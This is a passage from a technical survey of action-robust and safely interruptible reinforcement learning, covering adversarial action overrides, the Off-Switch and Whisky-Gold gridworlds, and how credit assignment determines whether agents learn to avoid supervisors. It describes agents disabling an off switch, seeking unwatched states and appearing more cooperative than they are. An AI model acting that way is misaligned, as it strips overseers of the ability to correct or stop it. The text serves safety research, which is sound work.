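They then ran both versions on other simulated robots without retuning. They tested the policies by replacing some of the chosen actions with random ones and by changing the robots' masses. On most robots, both versions beat DDPG, even without any disturbance. The results were published only as plots, so the size of the gains is hard to compare with later work.

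When no overrides happen, a best response to overrides can at most equal the ordinary optimal policy, so the objective itself can't explain the gain without disturbance. DDPG must have failed to find the optimal policy. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, a constraint on training that makes the result generalise better. The adversary also helps the agent explore. On Hopper, the version with replacement beat the baseline even without exploration noise, and in another test its gains disappeared when the adversary's actions were not executed during training.

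None of these tests measured performance against a worst-case override, which the method is meant to protect against. The best override probability on Hopper is the training setting that happened to produce policies that generalised well to new masses, not how often anything took control in the tests.

The version with replacement did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, where the agent has to keep a pole upright. This may be because the settings were tuned on Hopper and don't suit this task, or because an adversary with this much control knocks the pole over before the agent can learn to balance it. Liu and colleagues' ARRLC did well on a similar task when trained with κ = 0.2, so a strong adversary doesn't always prevent learning, though their method and setup were very different.

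The results also departed from the theory. With replacement, it shouldn't matter which side commits first, so training the adversary for several steps per actor step should give the same policy as the reverse, but it gave a worse one. Both cases used the same total number of training steps, so the actor received fewer updates when the adversary was trained more, which may fully explain the difference. Tessler and colleagues also consider that a stronger adversary may push training towards a poor solution more quickly. With blending, the implementation itself departed from the theory, because both networks are deterministic and the best policy may be random.

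### Small perturbations at every step

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, a July 2025 preprint, drops the adversary network. In its model, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to every action, and no component of δ may exceed a limit ε. Actions run from −1 to 1, and ε is between 0.15 and 0.3 depending on the task. A perturbation of this size is close to blending with α = 0.1, and the agent never loses control completely.

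The method trains a second critic with the target

r + γ min_{|δ| ≤ ε} Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

The algorithm searches for the minimum by starting from some δ and taking 15 to 20 small steps downhill. It can still get stuck in a local minimum, but it searches again for each state instead of relying on what a network learned from earlier searches. The actor maximises a weighted average of the ordinary and second critics' estimates, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. When the two gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other.

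The convergence proof has a gap because one step swaps the maximum over actions with the minimum over perturbations. The squared-reward example shows that this swap is not always valid. Keeping the original order repairs the proof for deterministic policies, but the method then finds the best deterministic policy, and a randomised one might do better.

OA-TD3 is the version built on TD3, an improved form of DDPG. In a simulated maze, ordinary TD3 steers a ball along the walls because that route is shortest, while OA-TD3 keeps the ball some distance from them. The main experiments use at least ten seeds per method. The table below gives average returns without disturbance and then under the strongest attack, which uses a critic trained against each finished policy.

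| Robot | TD3 | Better of the two 2019 methods | OA-TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average score in every test, but under the strongest attack its lead is convincing at most on Ant, where the best competitor, TD3 trained with random action noise, scored 2,130. On the other three robots, the lead is smaller than the reported error in OA-TD3's own score. Under a weaker attack that uses an ordinary critic, OA-TD3 leads the best rival method by more on Walker2d (4,006 against 3,189) and HalfCheetah (7,786 against 6,379).

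The 2019 methods were not tested on equal terms with OA-TD3. OA-TD3's settings were tuned for each task, while the older methods kept the settings recommended in 2019, which came from tuning DDPG on Hopper. The preprint doesn't state which base algorithm the older methods used. Every attack also adds a bounded perturbation, the kind of disturbance OA-TD3 trains for, and none replaces an action. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the older methods scored less than a sixth of TD3's return even when undisturbed. That looks more like failed training than a trade-off for robustness, especially since Tessler and colleagues found gains on most robots without disturbance.

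The comparison between OA-TD3 and TD3 is better controlled, because they share an implementation and most settings. But the extra search slows training. On Walker2d, the same number of steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9. OA-TD3 learned faster per step, so it reached TD3's undisturbed return in 2.7 hours.

These results are weak evidence about real overrides. An override can change the chosen action by 2, ten times the limit used to train OA-TD3 on Walker2d. When the test perturbations were twice the training limit, its return under the strongest attack fell to 351. But overrides would happen only occasionally, while this attacker acts at every step, so performance under one can't be inferred from performance under the other.

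### Teams with a malfunctioning member

Research on full replacement of actions has continued mainly with teams of agents. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one agent at a time may lose control of its actions while its teammates carry on. The method, MARTA, trains two extra learners. At each state, the *Switcher* decides whether any agent should malfunction and, if so, which one. The *Adversary* then picks the faulty agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible.

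The Switcher receives a penalty c for every malfunction it causes, so it learns to cause one only where the damage exceeds c. With c = 4, it would not cause a fault in a state where the team loses 3 points as a result, but it would at a crossing where the same fault causes a collision that loses 35. If c is zero, the Switcher can cause faults everywhere, and the team becomes too cautious. The penalty therefore lets the designer model an intruder who waits for a vulnerable moment. Faults can also persist, ending with a fixed probability at each step, but with the values tried (0.5 to 0.95) they last at most two steps on average.

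In another version, a limit on the number of malfunctions replaces the Switcher's cost, and the state includes the number remaining. Mguni and colleagues prove convergence when the Q-values are stored in a table or approximated linearly, and note that the proofs don't carry over to deep networks.

The experiments add MARTA to QMIX and VDN, two standard methods that build a team's value from separate estimates for each agent. The tasks are a road junction, food gathering, a chase and StarCraft battles. The table gives the final return and its standard deviation over three seeds.

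| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Food gathering | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| Chase | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 |
| StarCraft, 3 units | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |

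Each base method shares an architecture, most settings and a fault process with its MARTA version, so the two can be compared directly. QMIX and VDN can't be compared with each other because their test setups differed. At the road junction, for example, QMIX controlled six agents, and only one particular agent could fail, while VDN controlled four, and a different one could fail at each step.

The largest gain in the paper, 116.7%, is for VDN in the smallest StarCraft battle. The baseline's standard deviation there is larger than its mean, so with three seeds a single run could account for much of the difference. The gains in the chase and for VDN at the junction are much larger than the variation between seeds. MARTA can also slow learning. With QMIX at the junction, it ended ahead of the baseline but did worse over training as a whole.

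To separate the benefit of timing from the benefit of practising with faults, Mguni and colleagues replaced the learned Switcher with one that triggers faults at random with a fixed probability, much like a constant κ. The learned Switcher did much better in the chase. They also compared MARTA with EIR, a method designed for teammates who may deliberately turn against the team. The two performed about equally when one known agent could fail, and MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step during testing. This doesn't show that EIR is weaker against hostile teammates, the threat it was built for.

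### Other faults, and the need for common tests

A worn-out motor consistently delivers less torque than the controller commands, rather than replacing the command with a random or hostile one. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) models this by multiplying the agent's actions by factors that stay fixed for a whole episode. A policy with memory could in principle work out the factors from the robot's first few movements and compensate, which it couldn't do for an attack that changes at every step. The method doesn't cover delayed actions or motors that hit their limits.

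*Neetyabhas* (2026) uses blending outside robotics, applying the noisy action-robust MDP to simulated public policy. The adversary's share of the action represents people who break a lockdown or refuse a vaccine. Blending suits this problem well because a minority that ignores a policy weakens it without replacing it. The agents use DDPG and TD3, and the paper notes that no theoretical bounds apply to them.

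In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery policy sometimes takes over from the main one. One experiment trains the system on HalfCheetah with random noise added to every action, whichever policy chose it. The average return was 4,609 without noise, 4,212 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 2,813 at 0.10. At 0.20, it fell to 1,863 and the average number of falls rose from 164 to 1,659, because the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's corrections. A supervisor that acts through the agent's faulty motors is therefore subject to the same fault. The experiment tested no competing method, so it doesn't show whether another would tolerate more noise.

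These papers use different faults, base algorithms and tests, so their scores can't be combined into a ranking. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a shared library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, addresses this problem by recording which base algorithm each method builds on and which kind of change it is meant to handle. It tests methods both on common disturbances and on the ones they target. For overrides, a fair comparison would require building the 2019 replacement method and OA-TD3 on the same version of TD3, tuning them equally, and testing both against occasional replaced actions and small constant perturbations.

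## Choosing whether the agent should adapt to overrides at all

A best response avoids a supervisor's interruptions just as it avoids damage to the agent's motors, because both lower the return. A designer who wants the agent to avoid only the damage has to decide which overrides it should adapt to. Much of that decision depends on which action the learning algorithm credits in each update, a detail that is easy to overlook.

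*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the conflict with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the owner considers carrying more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the interventions teach the robot to stay inside and sort, even though the rewards were meant to favor carrying.

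### Which action gets the credit

We can treat each job as an undiscounted episode to see how an algorithm handles this. Inside, the robot can sort or go out. Outside, it can carry a box or return with nothing for a reward of 0. A shutdown replaces "carry" with "return".

Suppose the robot uses Q-learning and credits the executed action. After a shutdown, it updates the entry for "return", and the entry for "carry" stays at 1. It estimates the value of being outside as the higher of the two entries, which is 1. Going out therefore looks better than sorting, so the robot keeps going out, although it earns only 0.5 on average.

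Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without overrides. The reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, so each Q-table entry gets accurate samples no matter who picked the action. The maximum in the target is also calculated as if the agent will choose freely from then on. Overrides affect which entries the agent updates most often, but not the values those entries approach.

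If the robot credits the chosen action instead, it updates "carry" with a reward of 0 after every shutdown. That entry settles at 0.5, and the robot stays inside. The overrides are now part of the environment, whose transition probabilities are

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b p(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, b)

where p(b | s, a) is the probability that action b takes effect when the agent chooses a. Q-learning finds the best policy for this environment, which is the best response, provided that the override depends only on the state and the chosen action.

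The same algorithm with the same experience can ignore overrides or adapt to them, depending on which action the programmer stores in memory.

### Four objectives that overrides pull apart

Langlois and Everitt analyse this in their modified-action MDP, where an override may depend on the agent's whole policy. They compare four objectives that all lead to the same optimal behaviour in an ordinary MDP. Three of them use Q-values for executed actions and differ in which action they assume will come next:

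| Objective | Next action in the target | Example algorithm | Counts later overrides? | Counts an override of the present choice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximisation | none (compares whole policies) | evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | the one with the highest Q-value | Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | a fresh draw from the agent's own policy | virtual Sarsa | no | no |
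| Empirical policy value | the one that takes effect | empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

*Evolution strategies* try many variations of a policy and move towards those that earn more. They use no information about states or actions, so they can't rest on a wrong assumption about who controls the actions. A policy meets the reward-maximisation objective exactly when it is optimal given the overrides. But they usually need far more experience.

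The Bellman optimality equations contain no term for overrides, so their solution is the optimal policy of the underlying MDP, however complicated the supervisor's rule is. The virtual objective has the same solution. Virtual Sarsa uses the outcome of the executed action, but its target uses the Q-value of a hypothetical next action drawn from the agent's own policy. In the warehouse, both methods assign going outside a value of 1.

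Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that takes effect, which is "carry" half the time and "return" the other half. It values going outside at 0.5, so the robot stays inside. Once outside, though, the robot picks the action with the highest executed value, regardless of whether that choice might trigger an override.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of adapting. An agent can steer towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also change its current action, or the form of its policy, to avoid triggering an override. Reward maximisation gives an agent reasons to do both, while the empirical objective gives it reason to do only the first. The other two objectives give it no reason to do either, so it also has no reason to avoid damaging itself.

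### When the algorithms converge

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge with probability 1 to the Q-values of the environment without overrides. The proofs assume a table of Q-values, discounting, bounded rewards and learning rates that decrease in the usual way. Virtual Sarsa must also become greedy in the limit. Every action must take effect infinitely often in every state. ε-greedy exploration can't guarantee this, because a supervisor may block an action every time the agent tries it.

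The empirical objective may have no solution, because there may be no policy that is greedy with respect to its own values. Suppose an agent has three actions and γ = 0.9. The first is worth 2 and the second −2. The third gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. A supervisor replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy picks the third with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes picks the first action instead, the third is worth at least 2.8, so a greedy policy should always pick it. Once it does, the supervisor steps in, the value of the third action falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the first is better again.

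Langlois and Everitt's theorem for empirical Sarsa is too strong in stating that if a solution exists, it is unique and the algorithm converges to it. Suppose an agent can stay out of a workshop, for a reward of 0, or enter, where one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. A supervisor forces the good action on agents whose policy is to enter and the bad one on agents whose policy is to stay out. Each policy is then the greedy choice for an agent that follows it, so both solve the equations, and the outcome can depend on the agent's initial estimates. The error in the proof is that it averages the current and final Q-values over the same next actions, although the override may select different actions under each.

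This gap doesn't affect the results for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, whose targets approach a simple maximum. It also doesn't matter for empirical Sarsa when overrides follow a fixed rule that depends only on the state, a case Orseau and Armstrong had already proved separately.

### When empirical Sarsa finds the best response

Suppose the override probability κ(s) and the override policy σ depend only on the state. As exploration fades, empirical Sarsa's value for a state approaches

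V(s) = (1 − κ(s)) max_a Q(s, a) + κ(s) Σ_b σ(b | s) Q(s, b)

Orseau and Armstrong derive this limit to show what is wrong with Sarsa as an interruptible algorithm, but it is also the equation for the best response to a known override rule. The second term is the same whatever the agent chooses, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the present override. Empirical Sarsa therefore learns the full best response from experience, without knowing κ or σ, as long as the overrides happen during training.

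This fails when the override depends on the agent's choice. In the earlier example of the remote and local commands, empirical Sarsa picks the remote command, which has the higher Q-value but lets an intruder in. It correctly learns that the state is worth −6.9 when it makes that choice, so it may avoid the state. But once there, it makes the wrong choice every time.

Langlois and Everitt tested an extreme case with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override rule executes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so it favours actions that the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the first action, so it almost never took effect, and they averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of the probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. The lowest average, −0.54, came from REINFORCE, a basic *policy gradient* method,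 which adjusts the policy directly in the direction that seems to raise the return. Langlois and Everitt show that REINFORCE doesn't fit any of their four objectives and leave its behaviour to future work. This is a significant omission because many methods for training neural networks descend from REINFORCE.

### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't predict the outcome

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explained the difference between algorithms by whether they learn on-policy, like Sarsa, or off-policy, like Q-learning. The explanation is natural and fits the algorithms tested in the paper.

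Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it adapts to overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because its target uses actions drawn from its current policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa are also on-policy, but they give different results whenever the override depends on the action the agent chose. Q-learning that credits the chosen action adapts fully, even though it is still off-policy.

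The explanation fails because "on-policy" could refer to either the agent's own policy or the executed policy. Without overrides the two are identical, so the term is unambiguous. To predict what an algorithm will do, a designer has to check which action it credits and which next action enters its target.

Small implementation choices can therefore change the outcome. Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, is often used with *n-step returns*, which add several observed rewards to an estimate of later ones. The observed rewards come from executed actions, so they include the effects of overrides. Leike and colleagues report that with three-step returns Rainbow quickly learned to avoid a harmful change to its own policy that it otherwise accepted, and they turned n-step returns off for their comparison.

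### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues built two small test boards that require opposite responses. On both, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

On the Off-Switch board, the route to the goal passes through a cell where a supervisor interrupts the agent half the time. An interrupted agent is held there until the episode ends and gets a return of −100. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruptions. Pressing it earns more, but the designers don't want the agent to press it.

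On the Whisky-Gold board, a flask of whisky is on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

In the 2017 experiments, the on-policy algorithm A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a Sarsa update avoided it. Rainbow avoided the button only after Leike and colleagues modified their implementation to credit the action the interruption forced (up) instead of the one the agent proposed (left). The same change makes the warehouse robot go outside.

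Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with tables of Q-values and recorded which way each trained policy moved at its first real decision:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Every algorithm passed one test and failed the other, because each either takes overrides into account or doesn't. The two tests differ only in whether the designers want the agent to do so.

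The results match the theory, but the experimental setup helped produce that match. Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky board and, because random moves do little harm on a small board, biased the drunken moves away from the goal. On the Off-Switch board they used a fixed learning rate, because the decreasing rate that the theorems require propagated the loss from an interruption extremely slowly. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies, which they attribute to the fixed rate.

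In another of their tests, a supervisor judged the agent by simulating its policy. Only the reward-maximising algorithm learned to look more cooperative than it was. With Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, the flaw in the reward function remained visible to the supervisor.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong turned the wish for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions into a definition. An interruption scheme has three parts:

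- a function I(s), the probability that an interruption begins in state s
- a policy for the agent to follow while interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff
- a limit θ, between 0 and 1, on how often the agent complies

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ I(s) and its own policy otherwise, which is the usual mixture with κ = θ I(s). The agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions.

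The test for this is how much less reward the agent's own policy would earn than the best policy from time t onward if the interruptions stopped at t. The strong version of the definition requires this gap to shrink to zero as t grows, while the weak version requires only that its average over time shrink to zero.

By this definition, a best response to interruptions is generally not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state environment and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second. In the second state, it can earn another 1, unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving between the states is worth 2 and staying in the first is worth 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts the agent at least half the time in the second state, moving is worth less than 1.75. The best response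 is then to stay in the first state, where the supervisor never interrupts.

Q-learning that updates the value of the executed action meets the strong definition, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't meet even the weak one. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by sampling the next action in the update target from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt later called this algorithm virtual Sarsa.

Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It works through a list of all such environments, acts optimally for the first one consistent with its experience, and occasionally explores. No computer could run this agent, but with a suitable exploration schedule it meets the weak definition. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. The proof relies on the agent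 always planning as if it will choose its own later actions. The result does not cover a capable agent that predicts its interruptions and plans around them.

If a supervisor always pulls the agent back from the cliff edge, the agent never finds out what its other actions do there, and its values for them may stay wrong. The definition therefore lets the agent disregard some interruptions while it learns. One schedule that works sets both the exploration rate and the share of disregarded interruptions to 1/√n after n visits to a state. After 100 visits, the agent still disregards 10% of the interruptions there, and after 10,000 visits 1%. Multiplying the share by a small constant makes the agent comply more from the start, but it then learns more slowly in the states where it is interrupted. Neither disregarding more interruptions nor learning more slowly is attractive for a machine that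 can hurt someone, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ, the share of interruptions the agent obeys, could rise toward its limit faster.

### When other learners are interrupted too

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions aimed at another agent. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues show this in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since the small penalty for tailgating is less than the loss from being delayed. Adam can still take over, but he is afraid to. Making each car safely interruptible on its own doesn't solve this, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of the traffic.

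The original definition is hard to apply to several agents, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and learning may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep trying every action in every state, and that the distribution of the next update, given the current Q-values, the state and the action, does not depend on θ. Interruptions can then change which experiences the agents have, but not what they learn from each one.

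Q-learning meets these conditions if the agents explore enough and each one observes all the executed actions and stores a value for each combination. It fails to meet them if each agent observes only its own action. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 if they pick the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent currently prefers 1, and interruptions force it to pick 1 with probability θ. If the first agent picks 0, it earns the reward only if the second agent isn't interrupted and explores 0, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2. With ε = 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% with θ = 0.9. The first agent's value for picking 0 therefore depends on how often someone interrupts its partner.

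El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling to every agent when any of them is interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. Discarding data can also introduce bias. If the agents dropped every step that led to a particular state, they would learn to treat that state as unreachable. The method is valid in their model because an interruption depends on the state and not on the step's outcome. A supervisor who intervenes after seeing the first signs of trouble would violate this condition.

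Even then, the guarantee covers individual updates, not the final result. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may still push them towards a particular one. El Mhamdi and colleagues think neural networks might also overfit to the states that interruptions lead to, and suggest learning more often from steps long after the last interruption.

### What ignoring overrides costs

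An agent that ignores overrides gets a lower return whenever the overrides continue. The warehouse robot loses only 0.1 per job, and its owner may be happy to accept that. In the earlier ledge-and-detour example, with κ = 0.1, such an agent takes the ledge and gets −29.54 instead of −6.67. Ignoring overrides is therefore a poor way to handle faults and attackers, and makes sense only where the designer wants the agent to behave as if it would never be overridden again.

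Failing to adapt to overrides can cause problems even when they come from a supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but it should finish or secure what it is doing beforehand. A safely interruptible agent makes no such preparations, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. A grid controller that ignored planned maintenance could likewise begin a switching sequence that it won't be able to finish.

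Ignoring interruptions also gives the agent no reason to protect the off switch. If the button on the Off-Switch board lay on the shortest path to the goal, a Q-learning agent would walk over it and disable the interruptions, even though it would gain nothing from disabling them. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Interruptibility*, last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, treats the problem as part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct mistakes.

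The most serious objection is that an agent that ignores interruptions may miss information it needs. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from an intervention. In practice, supervisors often step in because the agent is doing something harmful that its rewards don't penalise. An agent that ignores these interventions will keep attempting the harmful action, and will complete it once the supervisor leaves. The agent may also fail to learn about dangers that its rewards do penalise. If a shield has blocked the "connect" command every time, the command's value in the table is still the initial zero, so the agent ranks it above any command with a negative value.

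Crediting the chosen action doesn't help with this, because an unsafe command then looks as good as the safe one that replaces it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes the same problem in neural network critics, which can overvalue unsafe proposals because a filter has corrected the consequences. Its method trains the policy to imitate the safe actions that the filter let through or substituted. The method gives more weight to actions that did better than expected and to steps where the filter intervened.

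### Learning from a correction without avoiding the corrector

An agent can learn from a supervisor by imitating its corrections or by being penalised for the proposals that needed correcting. Krasowski and colleagues list four options for a shielded agent: credit the chosen action, credit it with a penalty, credit the executed action, or make two updates after each correction, one for the executed action and one that penalises the chosen one. They expect crediting the executed action to suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, because that action didn't come from the agent's current policy.

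Where the penalty enters affects what the agent learns. If it is part of the reward, it propagates through the Q-values to earlier states, and the agent learns to avoid states where it gets corrected. This does little harm when an automatic shield checks every state, but when a human supervisor can't watch everything, it gives the agent an incentive to go to states the supervisor isn't watching.

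*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the penalty out of the reward. Its critic learns from the executed action, and a separate term in the actor's update discourages proposals that the filter would have to change. The penalty therefore affects what the agent proposes in a state, but not how it values that state. The agent still has an incentive to prefer states where the filter reduces its return less, because the critic's target also passes the next action through the filter, much as empirical Sarsa does with overrides.

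Markgraf and colleagues train the main critic on the safe action and a second critic, which handles the penalty, on the proposed action. The size of the penalty strongly affects how stable the second critic is. A small penalty worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, and where the best safe action is at the edge of what the filter allows.

### Treating faults and supervisors differently

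Langlois and Everitt point out that a single algorithm can pass the tests on both boards if the designer can decide which overrides count as part of the environment. Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it credited the action it chose rather than the random action that replaced it when the agent was drunk.

A controller that faces both kinds of override can credit the command that reached the equipment, after any change by the supervisor and before any fault. Suppose a grid controller chooses "connect", a human operator changes this to "hold", and a jammed switch connects the line anyway. The controller should update the Q-value for "hold". Over time, that Q-value comes to include the risk of a jam, so the controller learns to avoid states where a jam would be dangerous. The operator's changes affect how often the controller updates each Q-value, but not the value it approaches. Q-learning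 then converges to the best policy for a network where switches jam and nobody intervenes.

This works only if the fault depends on nothing but the state and the command, and if every command reaches the equipment often enough for the controller to learn its effects. The controller also needs a reliable record of the operator's changes. If an intruder sent commands through the operator's account, the record would attribute them to the operator, and the controller would learn to leave no margin for the attack.

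## Training in domains where failures cannot be tried out

If the grid controller in the earlier example learned only by running the real network, it would see about 26 intrusions in ten years, spread over thousands of combinations of load, voltage and battery level, so it would never encounter most of the dangerous situations. The operators can't speed up its learning by attacking their own network, because one successful attack could black out a city.

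### Safe exploration

*Safe exploration* means trying actions to learn while avoiding those that could end in catastrophe. It is part of safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines that field as maximising the expected return in problems where the agent must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, after deployment or both.

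Their survey divides methods into those that change how the agent explores and those that change what it tries to maximise. The first group guides exploration with a measure of risk or with outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. In the second group, a *worst-case* criterion measures a policy by its worst outcome, or by its return in the worst of several possible environments. A *risk-sensitive* criterion trades return against risk, for example by subtracting a multiple of the probability of ending in an error state. A *constrained* criterion maximises the return while keeping another quantity, such as the return's variance, within a limit.

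Klima and colleagues place their method between the worst case over possible environments and the weighted sum of return and risk. Rearranging the value that Q(κ) gives to a state shows why:

(1 − κ) max_a Q(s, a) + κ min_a Q(s, a) = max_a Q(s, a) − κ [max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)]

The right-hand side is a return minus κ times a measure of risk, which is how much the agent would lose if the worst action replaced the best one. It is also the worst-case value over all the environments that an attacker with override probability κ could create. If the overrides are random faults, an average replaces the minimum, so the formula no longer contains a worst case. This is why Klima and colleagues say that where exactly their method fits depends on the other controllers' objectives.

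A pure worst-case criterion would be a poor substitute. In Q̂-learning, which Matthias Heger proposed in 1994, the stored value of an action in a given state falls whenever the action turns out worse than before and never rises again, so a single freak accident can lower it permanently. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett tested this method on a cliff board with random disturbances and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's own β-pessimistic Q-learning was just as pessimistic at β = 0.5, although its agent sometimes reached the goal.

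Q(κ) changes only the objective that the agent maximises. The agent still explores by the ordinary ε-greedy rule, so the method prepares it for overrides but doesn't make its training safer.

### Putting the override into the update

Q(κ) is attractive for critical domains because no override has to happen during training. The designer must instead supply the override probability and a rule for what the override does. The override must also be limited to actions the agent could take, and each action must have the same effect whoever executes it. For example, if an intruder can open a circuit breaker that the controller cannot, the controller's table has no entry for that action.

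The agent must also know what the harmful actions do. Klima and colleagues describe their method as learning "without actually observing" the rare events, by which they mean the overrides, not the accidents. On the cliff board, eleven moves lead into the cliff: down from each of the ten cells above it, and right from the start. The agent learns the value of each move only by making it and falling. At their learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at zero needs 29 falls to come within 5% of a fixed target, so valuing all eleven moves that accurately would take more than 300 falls.

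This was no obstacle in their experiments because a fall only lost the agent points. The agents trained for 100,000 episodes with ε = 0.1. A Q-learning agent that follows the cliff edge would fall more than 20,000 times in that many episodes, given the 22% chance of falling per crossing estimated earlier.

García and Fernández note that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable. To avoid such states completely, the agent needs outside knowledge. For a power grid, this could come from records of past blackouts, from calculations of how current would flow after a given command, or from an engineer who fills in part of the table by hand. If the override is a worst-case attack, the engineer can represent the attacker with a reasonable estimate for the single most harmful command in each state, because Q(κ) uses only the highest and lowest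 values there.

### Simulating overrides, and sampling them more often

In a simulator, the agent can fail without causing real harm. The simplest approach is to let a simulated attacker take control with the same probability as in the real world, and train an ordinary algorithm that adapts to overrides. This needs no special update, and the simulation can include an attacker who keeps control for several steps or uses equipment the agent can't command.

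If an override happens in one episode out of 100, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, and the agent will learn from such a batch as though overrides didn't exist.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, deal with this by making the rare events more common and then correcting for it. One of their examples is an unusual wind that can crash a helicopter. No one can control the wind on a real flight, but a simulator can produce it as often as the designer likes. An agent trained in a world with too much wind would be too cautious, so the algorithm multiplies what it learns from each episode by

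w = (probability of the episode in the real environment) / (its probability in the simulator)

This is the importance sampling described earlier, applied to the environment instead of the agent's actions. Suppose an ordinary episode costs 10, an episode with an override costs 1,000, and the simulator triggers an override in half of all episodes instead of one in 100:

| | Real probability | Probability in simulator | Weight | Weighted cost |
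| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No override | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 19.8 |
| Override | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20.0 |

The true expected cost is 19.9. Every weighted simulated episode gives almost exactly this figure, whereas an unweighted episode from the real environment gives either 10 or 1,000.

A designer would not usually know that 0.5 is a good choice here. OFFER searches for it by alternating between a weighted policy gradient step, which improves the policy, and an update to the simulator's settings, which aims to reduce the variance of that gradient estimate. Rare events with large consequences contribute a lot of variance, so the algorithm learns to produce them more often, even if nobody has specified which events matter. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under several conditions, including that the simulator gives every event some chance of happening.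 Badly chosen settings slow learning but don't prevent it.

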